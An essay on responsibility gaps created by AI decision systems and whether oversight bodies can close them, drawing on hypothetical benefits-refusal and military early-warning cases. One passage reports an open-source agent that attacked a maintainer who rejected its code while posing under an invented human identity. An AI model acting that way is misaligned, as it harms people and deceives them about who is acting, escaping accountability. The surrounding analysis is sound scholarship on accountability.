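# Can Institutional Oversight Bodies Close Responsibility Gaps in AI Systems?

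## What a responsibility gap is and what an oversight body does

A responsibility gap arises when a harm calls for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers have argued about such gaps in governments and companies and, since 2004, in machines that learn. Artificial intelligence (AI) now shapes decisions about welfare claims, diagnoses and prison sentences, and software cannot take the blame when a decision goes wrong. One proposed remedy is an oversight body, a standing group with a mandate to examine an AI system and its use, and to advise on, approve, correct or stop it.

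### A wrongly refused benefit

In a hypothetical case, a woman loses her job and applies to her city for housing benefit. The benefits office runs every application through a machine-learning system that a software company trained on past claims. The system gives her application a high risk score and recommends refusal. A caseworker with sixty files to clear that day accepts the recommendation. The applicant was entitled to the money, and by the time she wins her appeal she has lost her flat.

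The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have had some causal control over the outcome, been able to know the action's possible consequences, and been free to act otherwise. Arguments about responsibility for AI are mostly about control and knowledge.

The developer built the model but did not decide this applicant's case. Its engineers tested the system and reported an error rate, but they could not have predicted this particular refusal. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and personal injury, argues that a developer misallocates responsibility by pleading that the exact path to the harm was novel or obscure. The argument seems to apply here too, because an engineer who knows that some refusals will be wrong has foreseen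 this kind of error, even without knowing which applicants it will affect.

The buyer, an official in the city's procurement department, chose the system after the IT department cleared it. IT staff check whether software is secure, compatible and stable. Slaw's *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2026) describes how organisations treat this technical clearance as approval of the whole system, including the legal and human rights questions that IT staff never examined. The buyer could have asked more questions, but the written clearance seemed to answer them.

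The caseworker was closest to the harm and had the formal power to overrule the system, but she had about eight minutes per file and saw the system's score without the reasons for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four tests for a fairly assigned role: it should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Carefully reviewing sixty files a day is hardly achievable, and it conflicts with the target of clearing them. The paper also warns against focusing on whoever has the nearest causal connection to a harm, since that person can end up taking the blame for faults they could barely see or control.

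The manager never saw the file, but set the daily target and decided that eight minutes would count as review, so the manager is probably the best candidate of the four. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the manager of a car company can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. Their argument depends on that knowledge, so a benefits manager who relied on the buyer, who relied on the IT department, has something of an excuse.

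Each of the four did something and may bear a little responsibility, but these small amounts do not seem to add up to responsibility for the loss of a home. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines the gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under leading theories and how much we should assign according to robust intuitions. If a storm had destroyed the flat despite every reasonable precaution, there would be no gap, because nobody would expect to find a culprit. Some writers doubt that AI creates a gap. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) finds no break in the chain of human intentional acts with current systems, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that a gap need not be a problem.

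### Why learning systems strain the conditions

The argument that AI produces a new kind of responsibility gap goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from ordinary machines, where responsibility follows control. The manufacturer writes an operating manual that specifies what the machine will do. Anyone who follows the manual can predict the machine's behaviour, and so takes over responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Even a candle has an implicit manual, so a user who burns their house down with one is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

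This arrangement fails when a machine learns, because no manual can specify what the machine will do afterward. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores images of the terrain it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was, and uses this data to choose its route. When it drives into a hole, neither the operator nor the programmer had enough control to bear the blame. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and correctly implemented, and that the rover acted on data it gathered after landing.

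He then traces how programmers gradually lose control. A programmer who writes explicit instructions can inspect and correct every line. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only probe it with test cases. A system that uses reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, and may keep learning while in use. It then cannot work without making errors, so its creator has to permit them. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

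If the software company froze its model before delivering it to the benefits office, the system doesn't learn from the claims it scores, so the rover is a poor comparison. The argument from opacity still applies, because a frozen network is no easier to interpret than a changing one.

Matthias also dismisses statistics rather quickly. He argues that knowing that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance would not help settle responsibility, because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But a city that uses a system knowing it will wrongly refuse one claimant in fifty has accepted those refusals, even if it doesn't know who those claimants will be. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly advertising its dangers.

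### Many hands

Even without any learning, the city would face the problem of many hands, which is that it's hard to hold any one person responsible for an outcome many people contributed to. The standard computing example is the Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Any one of these might have been harmless alone, and the investigators found it hard to blame a single person.

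Responsibility becomes harder to assign over time. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens observes that people join a committee, add a rule of their own and leave before anyone learns that the rule works badly. What the organisation does is then often, he writes, a product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

Even a small committee can open a responsibility gap of its own if it votes point by point. Da Silva discusses a voting puzzle from the philosophy of group agency that shows how. Suppose a panel of three must find the benefits system accurate, lawful and open to appeal before the city may buy it, and the panel settles each point by majority vote. One member objects only to the system's accuracy, another only to its lawfulness, and the third only to its appeals process. Every point passes by two votes to one, so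 the city buys a system that all three members would have rejected, and each can truthfully say that she opposed it.

### Four gaps rather than one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think writers in the debate after Matthias treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps with different causes, and all four occur in the benefits office.

The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. Culpability means blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control, and AI gives people more legitimate excuses. In the benefits case, the gap remains after the developer, buyer, caseworker and manager have each given their excuses. It matters for deterrence as well as justice, because people who can reliably escape blame have less reason to be careful.

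A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own actions to one another. For example, an applicant may ask a caseworker why she refused his claim, and she may not know, partly because the AI model is opaque and partly because no one person can see how the whole process fits together. The gap exists even if nobody is accusing anyone.

Public accountability is the duty of public agents to explain their actions to a public forum such as a council or a court. Gaps in it often have organisational causes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how discretion moved from caseworkers, who met with claimants, to the programmers and data analysts who turn legislation into software, many of them at private firms. They cite Virginia Eubanks's reporting on American states whose welfare contractors could not or would not disclose why their systems had failed. Tech Policy Press'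 *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* adds that residents complain to elected officials once the harm is visible, but other people set the system's priorities much earlier, when they designed and authorised it.

The gap in active responsibility concerns future harm. People who build or use a system may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it. An executive at the software company may believe that faster decisions help the public and that the city is responsible for wrongful refusals. If the city believes the company is responsible, nobody counts the wrongful refusals.

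The distinctions matter because closing one gap can leave another open. Software that displayed the reasons for each score would help the caseworker answer the applicant, but it would not give her more time or settle who is to blame. Da Silva objects to the list itself. He argues that the mismatch between deserved and assignable responsibility is a distinct phenomenon, and that grouping it with three related problems invites people to solve those and assume they have solved it too. The objection is reasonable and also applies to oversight bodies, which might make the office explain itself very well and still leave the applicant with nobody to blame.

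### Accountability as a relation

Accountability, in the sense relevant to oversight bodies, is narrower than responsibility. Bovens defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the benefits case, the actor could be the office and the forum an ombudsman, a court or the city council. Publishing the model's error rate on a website would provide transparency but not accountability, because a forum would still have to read it, ask about it and be able to act on the answer.

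An actor can be accountable without being at fault. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, point to strict liability, where the law makes someone answer for a harm regardless of blame. Institutional remedies are appealing in large part because a city can decide in advance who will have to answer, without first working out who is culpable.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the highest official to answer for everyone below, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He finds individual judgement the most morally adequate, but that approach was not enough in the benefits case. Holding the office to account avoids having to find the right person, but gives a rather impersonal answer.

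In an accountability relation, an oversight body may be either the forum that questions the office or the actor that answers to others for the AI system's part in decisions. These roles need different designs, but proposals do not always distinguish them. A body that answers for the system needs a forum above it because, as Novelli and colleagues note, an actor accountable only to itself is not accountable.

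Sometimes nobody can be held responsible in the actor's place. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions under which accountability is unachievable, however hard people try. It then examines OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and finds 17 of these conditions using public documents, including a report that one agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent had used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. One case cannot show how common this is. The useful claim is that only changing how people and institutions are arranged can help in such cases, and creating an oversight body is one such change.

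### Four kinds of oversight body

"Oversight body" covers groups with very different powers, and many real bodies combine several of them.

| Kind of body | What it can do | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Give an opinion that others may ignore | Warns the city that caseworkers will have no time to review scores |
| Approving | Permit, refuse or set conditions on use | Blocks the system until caseworkers can see the reasons for a score |
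| Investigating | Demand records, question staff, report findings | Traces the refusal to a fault in the records of past claims |
| Sanctioning | Impose penalties or order redress | Fines the office or orders it to compensate the applicant |

Bovens's definition of accountability helps to judge this classification, although he does not use it himself. In his terms, advice given before a decision is consultation. It may well improve the decision, but it lacks the judgement and consequences that make an actor accountable.

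An approving body has more power, because a veto counts as a consequence, but its approvals can become outdated. Erpenbach (2026) advises company boards to treat major model updates, changes of provider and new uses as events that may reopen an approval. Suppose the city approved the benefits system to put files in a sensible order, and the office later began using its scores to refuse claims instead. The approval on file would be for a use the office had abandoned.

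Many ombudsmen and audit offices can expose mismanagement and recommend improvements but cannot enforce them, so they generally rely on others, such as a parliament, to apply pressure. Bovens used "may face consequences" instead of "sanctions" in his definition partly to avoid excluding ombudsmen, who can be very effective in securing redress. Courts and disciplinary tribunals can impose penalties themselves, but normally only after the harm has occurred and someone has established what happened.

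### Where to put accountability

Proposals for closing the gaps fall into three camps. The individual account assigns a person to each decision or system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires that natural persons be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and to intervene in or halt them, and governance frameworks that make a named person accountable for a system's risks. Assigning a person is mainly an attempt to close the culpability gap, and also the moral accountability gap if that person understands the system well enough to explain it.

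The technical account focuses on system design. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing autonomous agents, targets the culpability and public accountability gaps with records that let investigators trace a harm to its causes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope to address all four gaps through meaningful human control. This design standard requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to people who understand the system.

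In the institutional account, a standing body decides whether and how an organisation may use an AI system. This aims most directly at the gap in public accountability, because it creates a place to ask questions, and the gap in active responsibility, because it creates a group whose job is to prevent harm. Mitja Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, which is about military decisions to resort to force, argues that an AI oversight body can also create the conditions for individuals to take responsibility for what a machine decided. Such a body could then address the culpability gap as well.

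## The argument for an AI oversight body

Sienknecht argues for an oversight body in about the hardest setting there is, a government deciding whether to go to war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways AI could enter such a decision. An automated defence could start the fighting itself, for instance if two navies' underwater drones provoked each other, or if software retaliated against a cyberattack. Alternatively, a decision-support system could give predictions and recommendations to ministers and generals, who would still make the choice. The person who gives the order in the second case may know very little about where the recommendation came from, even though human involvement makes this case look less worrying.

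### The steps of the argument

Sienknecht's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible for what it decides or recommends.
2. No single person can be responsible for the machine's decision either, because the system is opaque and many hands contributed to it.
3. When such a system shapes a decision to use force, there is therefore a responsibility gap.
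4. A gap of this kind is unacceptable where the decision may kill people.
5. Somebody else must therefore take responsibility for the machine's decisions. This is proxy responsibility.
6. A person can take on that responsibility only if the organisation around them makes it possible.
7. An AI oversight body creates the necessary preconditions, so a state should build one into its decision process.

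The fourth step comes from an earlier conference paper, *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024). The sixth is implicit, but the conclusion needs it.

Step 1 doesn't depend on how capable the system is, because a model could outperform every analyst in the ministry and still have nothing to lose by being wrong. Erskine and Miller worry that people who mistake fluent output for considered judgement may start to treat the machine as the responsible party, which lets political and military leaders "off the moral hook".

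Step 2 is easier to dispute, and Toni Erskine, a colleague of Sienknecht's, more or less does so. Erskine, a professor of international politics, led the Australian National University project on AI and decisions to go to war that produced this work. The project's policy report, Erskine (2025), *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, collects recommendations from its researchers. In one contribution, Erskine writes that responsibility for going to war stays with the state's leaders and the relevant executive and legislative bodies, and that advice from an AI system neither moves nor dilutes it. If that is right, a prime minister who orders a strike is responsible for it, and it is hard to see a responsibility gap.

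The two positions are compatible if they concern responsibility for different things. The prime minister answers for choosing war on the evidence she had. But she has a fairly good excuse for not knowing that a number on her screen came from a model trained on unrepresentative data. Somebody ought to answer for that number, and proxy responsibility has to cover only that. On this reading the gap is smaller than step 3 suggests, though it still matters if the number changed her decision.

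The word "proxy" in step 5 can mislead because philosophers also use it for the opposite arrangement, in which the proxy is the one who acts. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) discusses people and groups who act through someone else, such as a landlord who sells a house through an estate agent. The estate agent can explain himself and take some of the blame. In Sienknecht's sense, a machine that can do neither acts, and the proxy is the human who answers for it. She calls this "second-order" responsibility in her contribution to the policy report. The closest everyday comparison is probably a dog owner's responsibility for a bite.

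Step 2, where no individual can be responsible, is compatible with step 7, where individuals can, because step 2 describes an organisation as it stands, in which nobody has enough knowledge or control. The body is supposed to change that before the decision arrives. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) offers some support by arguing that taking up an oversight role already brings forward-looking obligations, so nobody needs to attach responsibility to the role afterwards. On this view, an overseer who never asks how a model was tested has failed in her duty, even if she could not have predicted the particular error.

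An oversight body works better for the gap in active responsibility than for the gap in culpability. Philosophers disagree about whether people can become responsible for something just by agreeing to be, so Sienknecht is wise to claim only that the body creates preconditions for responsibility.

### From a web of people to a department

Sienknecht (2024) bases her account of proxy responsibility on relations between people. If a machine can't be responsible, people around it have to be, and a more autonomous machine needs a denser network of these proxy relations. Software that spots tanks in satellite photographs might need only one analyst who is responsible for checking its matches. If the software recommended a strike, separate people might have to answer for the data, the model, the threshold for raising an alarm and the advice that reached the minister.

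Adding people who each answer for a small part could recreate the problem that the denser web was supposed to solve, unless someone keeps track of how the parts fit together. An institution is an obvious candidate for that job. By June 2025, Sienknecht had proposed dividing the decision process into compartments and setting up an AI department to connect the institutions involved.

In her recommendations in the policy report, she describes this department in more detail and also calls it an AI oversight body. It would advise the groups involved in a decision to use force. It would sit "horizontally" in the military's structure, which presumably means beside the existing commands rather than above them. It would also have strong links to the political, legal and economic systems. Its members would come from civil society, law, ethics and technology, and would include developers, decision-makers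 and the integrators who fit AI systems into existing organisations.

The body Sienknecht proposes would be well informed but not very independent, because developers and decision-makers would sit on it and assess their own work. The people best able to explain a model's flaws may be those who would look worst if the flaws came out. The body would also be only advisory, so a general could hear its objections and proceed anyway.

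She also describes the body as a mechanism for democratic oversight, which seems optimistic for a committee of experts within the armed forces. Voters don't choose its members, and members of parliament may never see its advice. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in international law. The law can hold a state responsible for authorising an autonomous system, even when the attack comes much later, but it doesn't oblige the state to show the record of that authorisation to its legislature, an independent body or the public. The paper proposes using the committees that already handle classified material in democratic states. Sienknecht's body could produce an excellent record, but a committee of this kind, outside the military and with the right to ask questions, would still need to read it.

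Sienknecht warns that decision-support systems attract less public debate than autonomous weapons because they are less visible, and that many can escape scrutiny during development because they also have civilian uses. A summarising tool that a ministry bought for trade reports could later be used to summarise troop movements without anyone treating it as military technology. This risk strengthens the case for an oversight body, because a body with a mandate to examine every system that feeds into decisions on force would have a reason to look for such a tool.

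Her main safeguard would be an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, meaning those with no human in the loop. This fits her argument, since it is hard to answer for a machine's decision if nobody was in a position to question it. The ban is awkward for automated defences that work faster than people can think, and an advisory body would be little use once one of them had fired.

### What the body would have to do

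An organisation has to restore the conditions of control, knowledge and freedom before anyone can reasonably be held responsible for what a machine does. The work of Sienknecht and her colleagues on the Australian project suggests three tasks for an oversight body.

The first is to translate between people who judge by different standards. A system logic is the set of rules and aims used to judge decisions in a domain such as politics or engineering. The idea is similar to the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's account of law, politics and the economy as separate systems, each based on its own distinction. Law, for example, is based on the distinction between legal and illegal, and the economy on that between payment and non-payment. In a decision on war, a politician may ask whether allies will agree, a general whether the operation will work, a lawyer whether the threat justifies self-defence,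 and an engineer whether the model did well on test data.

The obstacle is that these people can read the same document and understand it differently. An engineer may consider 94% accuracy on a test set a good result, but the lawyer needs to know whether an attack is imminent, and she can't infer that from the accuracy figure. Luhmann also thought of organisations as chains of decisions, each a premise for the next. An algorithm's score can enter such a chain as though somebody had decided it, and by the time it reaches the lawyer it looks like an established fact.

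Translation restores the knowledge condition by putting facts the organisation may already have into a form the decision-maker can use for her choice. In the policy report, the sociologist Jenny Davis argues for keeping high-ranking officers and intelligence specialists at the centre of decisions and teaching them the basics of AI. She thinks people with mainly technical skills are inadequate for that role, so an oversight body that followed her advice would not leave translation to its engineers.

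The second task is training, because people who can't question a recommendation tend to accept it. Erskine wants leaders to learn that AI systems work by statistical inference and that their outputs are "data-driven guesses". Yee-Kuang Heng, another contributor to her report, recommends a "challenge function", in which staff routinely question AI-assisted intelligence analysis. He wants governments to build this habit before a crisis begins.

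Training mostly restores officials' knowledge, but it can also make them freer to reject a score. An official who doesn't know how to test a score is formally free to reject it, but if an attack followed, she would struggle to defend that choice at an inquiry. Accepting the score is safer for her career. Training could give her reasons she could defend later, though these recommendations are not supported by experiments showing that it changes what officials do.

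The third task is to adapt the organisation. Erskine and Davis expect AI systems to reroute information, bypassing or cutting existing chains of command and the lines of accountability that follow them. They recommend redrawing those lines and maintaining rigorous review. They also warn that deference can become part of procedure, for instance when managers shorten the time for checking predictions because the predictions are usually right. The benefits office that allowed eight minutes per file had done something similar.

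Reorganisation restores control and some freedom. Someone needs the authority and time to send a recommendation back, and protection from an angry superior. It would also help to have one office keep track of which systems are in use. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them protective of their independence. If each adopts its own AI, the president could receive several competing assessments in a crisis, or a compromise that hides the disagreement.

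All this takes time, which may be scarce in a military crisis. Osonde Osoba, who contributed to the same report and favours governance programmes for military AI, describes a scenario in which slow procedures delay a state's decisions and weaken its ability to deter an enemy. An oversight body that required a meeting for every alert would help an aggressor. The body should probably do most of its work when a system is introduced or changed. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams recommend something similar, with experts assessing a system's risks and specifying in advance which events would require a new assessment.

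### Integrators

People who rarely get much attention already do some of this work. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) divide the people around a military AI system into developers who create it, users who rely on it, and integrators who fit it into the existing organisation. Integrators may be project managers, lawyers, systems engineers or specialists in interface design. They tell developers how officers will use the system and teach officers what its output means. In the benefits office, the integrator would have been whoever decided to show caseworkers the risk score without any reasons.

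The group, based at Cambridge and the European University Viadrina, argues that technology often fails at the point where people use it. In the Second World War, Japanese forces reused codewords, which helped American cryptographers uncover the plan to attack Midway. In 2025, senior American officials discussed an imminent strike on Yemen in a group chat on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. The app's encryption worked, but an automatic contact suggestion had stored the journalist's number under someone else's name.

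Müller and colleagues are confident that trained integrators would have caught the Signal problem. Integrators might have, but the officials should not have been using Signal for this purpose at all, and people who ignore one rule may ignore the specialist who reminds them of it. Müller and colleagues are more persuasive when they give three reasons why integrators have a hard time.

One source of responsibility gaps is the technology. A state makes few decisions to go to war, and each usually involves a new enemy, so developers have little relevant data. Nor can anyone easily check the system's advice afterwards. After a pre-emptive strike, for example, nobody can find out whether the other side would have attacked. An accountability forum therefore can't just compare the recommendation with what happened. It has to judge how people produced the recommendation and what they did with it.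 That requires records from the time, which an oversight body is well placed to insist on.

Another source is the integrator's own position, which Müller and colleagues call a "sandwich position" because integrators have to understand two groups who may barely understand each other. Their users can include ministers and senior officers with the power to overrule them or, if the integrators are outside consultants, to end their contracts. Integrators may therefore keep quiet about problems. They also have some power, since nobody can install the system properly without them, but Müller and colleagues leave open whether they should use it to influence how the state makes these decisions.

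The remaining difficulties arise from how people interact with the machine. Users often want something simpler than developers think is safe. When the American military tested AI planning tools in the early 2000s, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the flexible but complicated method provided. If an integrator adds too many checks, a powerful user may get annoyed, abandon the official system and quietly use a public chatbot.

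To deal with these problems, the paper offers ten "pillars", each a heading for questions to ask over the life of a system. The first covers whether to build it at all, and others cover training data, documentation, feedback, explanation, politics and emergencies. Müller and colleagues apply them to a hypothetical government that wants to use an off-the-shelf language model in decisions about war. Their integrator would begin by asking whether this can be done responsibly, since early studies found that such models could suddenly escalate a conflict. If the project went ahead, the integrator might log all the model's inputs and outputs, test its outputs against military and legal doctrine, and require several people to verify its advice independently before any attack. The system would also have a central off switch.

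The paper's organisational recommendations are more modest and perhaps more useful. It recommends that integrators be involved before developers build the model and receive mandatory induction training. It also recommends that governments set minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities, arrange regular discussions with users and offer contracts that reflect a safety-critical job. The related brief in Erskine's report calls for clear rules about who is accountable when something goes wrong.

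Müller and colleagues say that people in industry, research and teaching have tried and tested the pillars. But their military case is imaginary, and they base their ratings of what each group understands on their own experience of advising mathematicians and AI experts. We can still only guess that the pillars would improve a decision about war. The analysis of power seems sound without such a test, and it gives a practical argument for Sienknecht's body. She would give integrators a seat on it, so an integrator whose general refused to listen could turn to the body instead.

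### A warning system reports an 80% chance of attack

In a hypothetical country, a warning system processes satellite images, radio traffic and shipping data. It estimates an 80% chance that a neighbouring state will attack within 72 hours. The defence minister must decide whether to recommend bombing the neighbour's airfields first. The country has no oversight body, and the relevant knowledge is scattered across the ministry and its contractor.

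| Person | What they know | Chance to object | Answer at a later inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Half the scenarios in the training data ended in an attack | None, because the warning is secret | The model met its specification |
| Integrator | The same, and that the display doesn't mention it | Asked for a note on the screen, but the general's staff refused | He has the email |
| Intelligence analyst | The neighbour holds exercises every autumn, so she puts the chance of attack at 5% | Reports to a different office | Nobody asked her |
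| Legal adviser | The law on self-defence | Can object to the strike, but takes the 80% as given | The facts were for others to establish |
| Minister | The number | Can reject it | She relied on an approved system |

According to the developer, attack and no attack were equally common in the training data, so the odds began at 1 to 1. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If the score is accurate for that data, the system has found evidence that is four times as likely when an attack is coming as when it isn't.

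The analyst's 5% means the real starting odds were 1 to 19, not 1 to 1. Multiplying these by four gives 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. Even that may be too high, because the analyst probably looked at some of the same satellite images, so the calculation counts them twice. A one-in-six chance of attack is alarming, and the minister should certainly put her air defences on alert, but the case for bombing is much weaker.

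Nobody in the table is lying or especially lazy. If the minister recommends the strike and the government goes ahead, she and her colleagues will answer in parliament for the war, as Erskine would insist, but no one will answer for the 80% figure.

Suppose the country had set up an oversight body a year earlier. When the system arrived, the body asked how the system had learned, and a member who was a developer explained the training data. The integrator, who also had a seat, raised the problem with the display. The body could only advise, but the minister accepted its recommendation that no score should reach her without an independent estimate of how likely an attack was before considering the score. She also agreed that a trained duty member would assess every serious warning and sign the assessment.

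On the evening of the warning, the duty member calls the analyst and learns about the autumn exercises. She calculates the chance of attack and tells the minister that it is at most about one in six, and that fuel convoys moving towards the border would raise it. The legal adviser now has a usable figure and doubts that it is high enough for the attack to count as imminent. The duty member records all of this.

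The duty member now answers for the assessment. If she had not called the analyst, an inquiry could fairly blame her, since she had the knowledge, authority and time to do so. The head of the body answers for the rules on using the system, and the minister still answers for her own recommendation. The minister can no longer claim ignorance, because the record shows what she knew. Removing that excuse may be the most valuable thing an advisory body can do, but it may also give ministers a reason not to want one.

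The example relies on assumptions that favor the oversight body. It assumes a fault that an expert could find by asking a sensible question. If the system had failed in a way that no reasonable check would reveal, the duty member would still have to explain what she did, but it would be unfair to blame her for the error. The example also assumes that there is an inquiry with access to secret documents. Without one, her signature would stay in a secret file.

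In September 1983 a Soviet computer system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. No committee could have met in the time he had, so an oversight body could have helped only beforehand, by influencing who was on duty, what he knew about the system's faults and whether he was allowed to treat its warnings as false.

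## Philosophical objections and rival ways to assign responsibility

In the warning-system example, one call to the right analyst was enough to correct the machine's figure. An oversight body faces a harder case when its members do everything right and the system still causes harm.

Suppose the city with the benefits system sets up an oversight body, and its head agrees in writing to answer for the system. She tests it before launch, checks a sample of refusals every month and makes the software company report every change to the model. Later, the company updates the model, and another firm updates the address records that the model uses. Each update passes its tests, but together they make the system treat hostel residents as homeowners. Caseworkers follow the system's advice and refuse benefits to thirty of these residents before the next monthly check reveals the mistake. Experts later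 agree that no reasonable test would have caught it sooner.

If the head's signature makes her responsible for those refusals, a city can close a responsibility gap by appointing someone. If it doesn't, the city has only decided in advance whom to blame and has put her in a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system failure over which she had little control.

### Taking responsibility at will

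Some philosophers think people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, much as making a promise creates an obligation. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener calls this a normative power and notes that he defended the idea in earlier work on autonomous weapons, though he did not accept every version of it.

In the boldest version, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a senior commander accept, in advance, blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command, even if she did not cause the harm. Accepting this would be a condition of the job. They compare her to a patient who consents to an operation and so gives up the right to complain about certain risks.

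Kiener objects that blame depends on fault. If the commander was careless, people can blame her whether or not she signed anything. If she took every reasonable care, blaming her is a mistake even if she signed, because declaring that you deserve blame doesn't make you deserve it.

A defender of the proposal could appeal to strict liability, under which the law can punish people without proof of fault. But strict criminal liability mostly covers minor offences with little stigma, and it usually falls on those who gain most from the risky activity. A commander whose robot shoots surrendering soldiers is accused of an atrocity, and she is hardly the main beneficiary of the weapon. Agreeing in advance to take responsibility gives her little control, since she can't know what she is agreeing to. It would be fairer to let her accept or decline responsibility after each incident, but then the gap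 would close only if she chose to accept.

His own, more modest proposal was that people can make themselves answerable, before or after a harm. They then owe those harmed an explanation, and often an apology and steps to prevent a repeat. The argument builds on David Owens's account of promises, in which promises bind because it is good for people to have some authority over what others owe them. A hostel resident whom the city wrongly refused may want someone to owe her an explanation as well as a corrected payment, and may want to decide when that obligation is settled.

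Only people involved in developing or using the system have this power, because an apology from a stranger means little and may even be insulting. Answering is also a much lighter burden than punishment, so an employer can fairly make it a condition of the job.

This seems right, and it handles the head's case fairly well. Her signature obliges her to explain to the thirty applicants what her checks covered, why they missed the error and what will change. This closes the gap in moral accountability, but it does not make her guilty, so the culpability gap remains. The limit on who can take responsibility also rules out token appointments. If the city recruited a retired judge to sign for a system he had never examined, he would have nothing to explain. An oversight body therefore needs access to the system before its members' signatures mean much.

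The comparison with promises is weaker in one respect, because a promise normally needs someone to accept it and the hostel residents had no say in who would answer to them. They might have preferred the leader of the council.

### Responsibility as a fair assignment

Kiener assumes that some facts about responsibility hold whatever institutions decide. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, instead holds that a person is responsible when an institution fairly assigns responsibility to them. He models this on John Rawls's theory of justice, in which people learn what they owe each other economically from fair institutions, since nobody could work it out from their own transactions.

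Smith gives three reasons for treating responsibility this way. First, the individual approach can burden people unfairly. For example, a drone clearing a room may classify someone as a combatant in a split second, using sensor data that its commander could not process in time. Second, institutions shape what people can do, through training, doctrine and the tools they buy. Third, some values are collective, such as the legitimacy of a war or the trustworthiness of the testing that a soldier relies on.

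Smith uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will hold, to find a fair assignment of responsibility. Someone who expected to be a defence executive might choose rules that protect executives. But if she didn't know her position, she might turn out to be a young lieutenant deciding whether to use the drone in combat, so she would insist that the executives, politicians and trainers behind it are accountable too. She would not excuse lieutenants entirely, because she might hold one of those other positions.

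Smith also splits accountability into parts that can go to different people. A manufacturer might pay compensation while a commander loses a promotion. He leaves the final distribution open, but for the head of the city's oversight body it might look like this:

| Form of accountability | Would people accept it for a faultless head? | Who else could bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the error | Yes, because she has the records | Engineers at both firms |
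| Compensation | No, because it could ruin her | The city and the firms |
| Loss of promotion | Possibly, as an incentive to take care | Managers who set her budget |
| Public condemnation | No, because she did nothing wrong | Anyone who hid a known fault |
| Criminal punishment | No, for the same reason | Anyone who broke the law knowingly |

The third row shows a limit of Smith's account. Smith wants institutions to distribute accountability according to effectiveness and fairness, rather than direct moral responsibility. People behind the veil might well accept a rule that denies any head a promotion when her system fails, since proving carelessness is difficult and the rule would keep heads alert. The rule's fairness can justify denying her the promotion, just as a fair rota can justify making someone work at Christmas, but it doesn't mean she did anything wrong. Smith's account therefore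 works for burdens that can be shared, but Kiener's objection still applies to blame.

The account is strongest when it covers more than the person nearest the harm. Smith, who has taught military ethics to officers, describes computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics and, indirectly, to influence what the military buys. The simulations include no civilians, and the consultants leave the laws of war to others. A new lieutenant later has to follow those laws with tools chosen partly on the basis of the simulations. An oversight body with a mandate to examine purchasing could ask why the simulations leave out civilians.

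It could also write down who bears which kind of accountability before anything goes wrong. But its members would know which posts they held, so they would need people in other positions to check their work. Smith's examples are all people inside the system, such as officers, executives and politicians. Benefit applicants should be behind the veil too, and they would probably want stricter rules than the officials.

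### The institution or its proxies

Perhaps the city itself should answer for the refusals. Erskine argues that an organisation can be a moral agent, with duties of its own, if it meets certain conditions. It needs an identity beyond that of its members and a procedure that can commit it to decisions some or all of them oppose. It must also be able to act on those decisions, exist continuously and conceive of itself as a unit. Most states and companies qualify. The G7 does not, because it has no formal structure for deciding and acting as one body.

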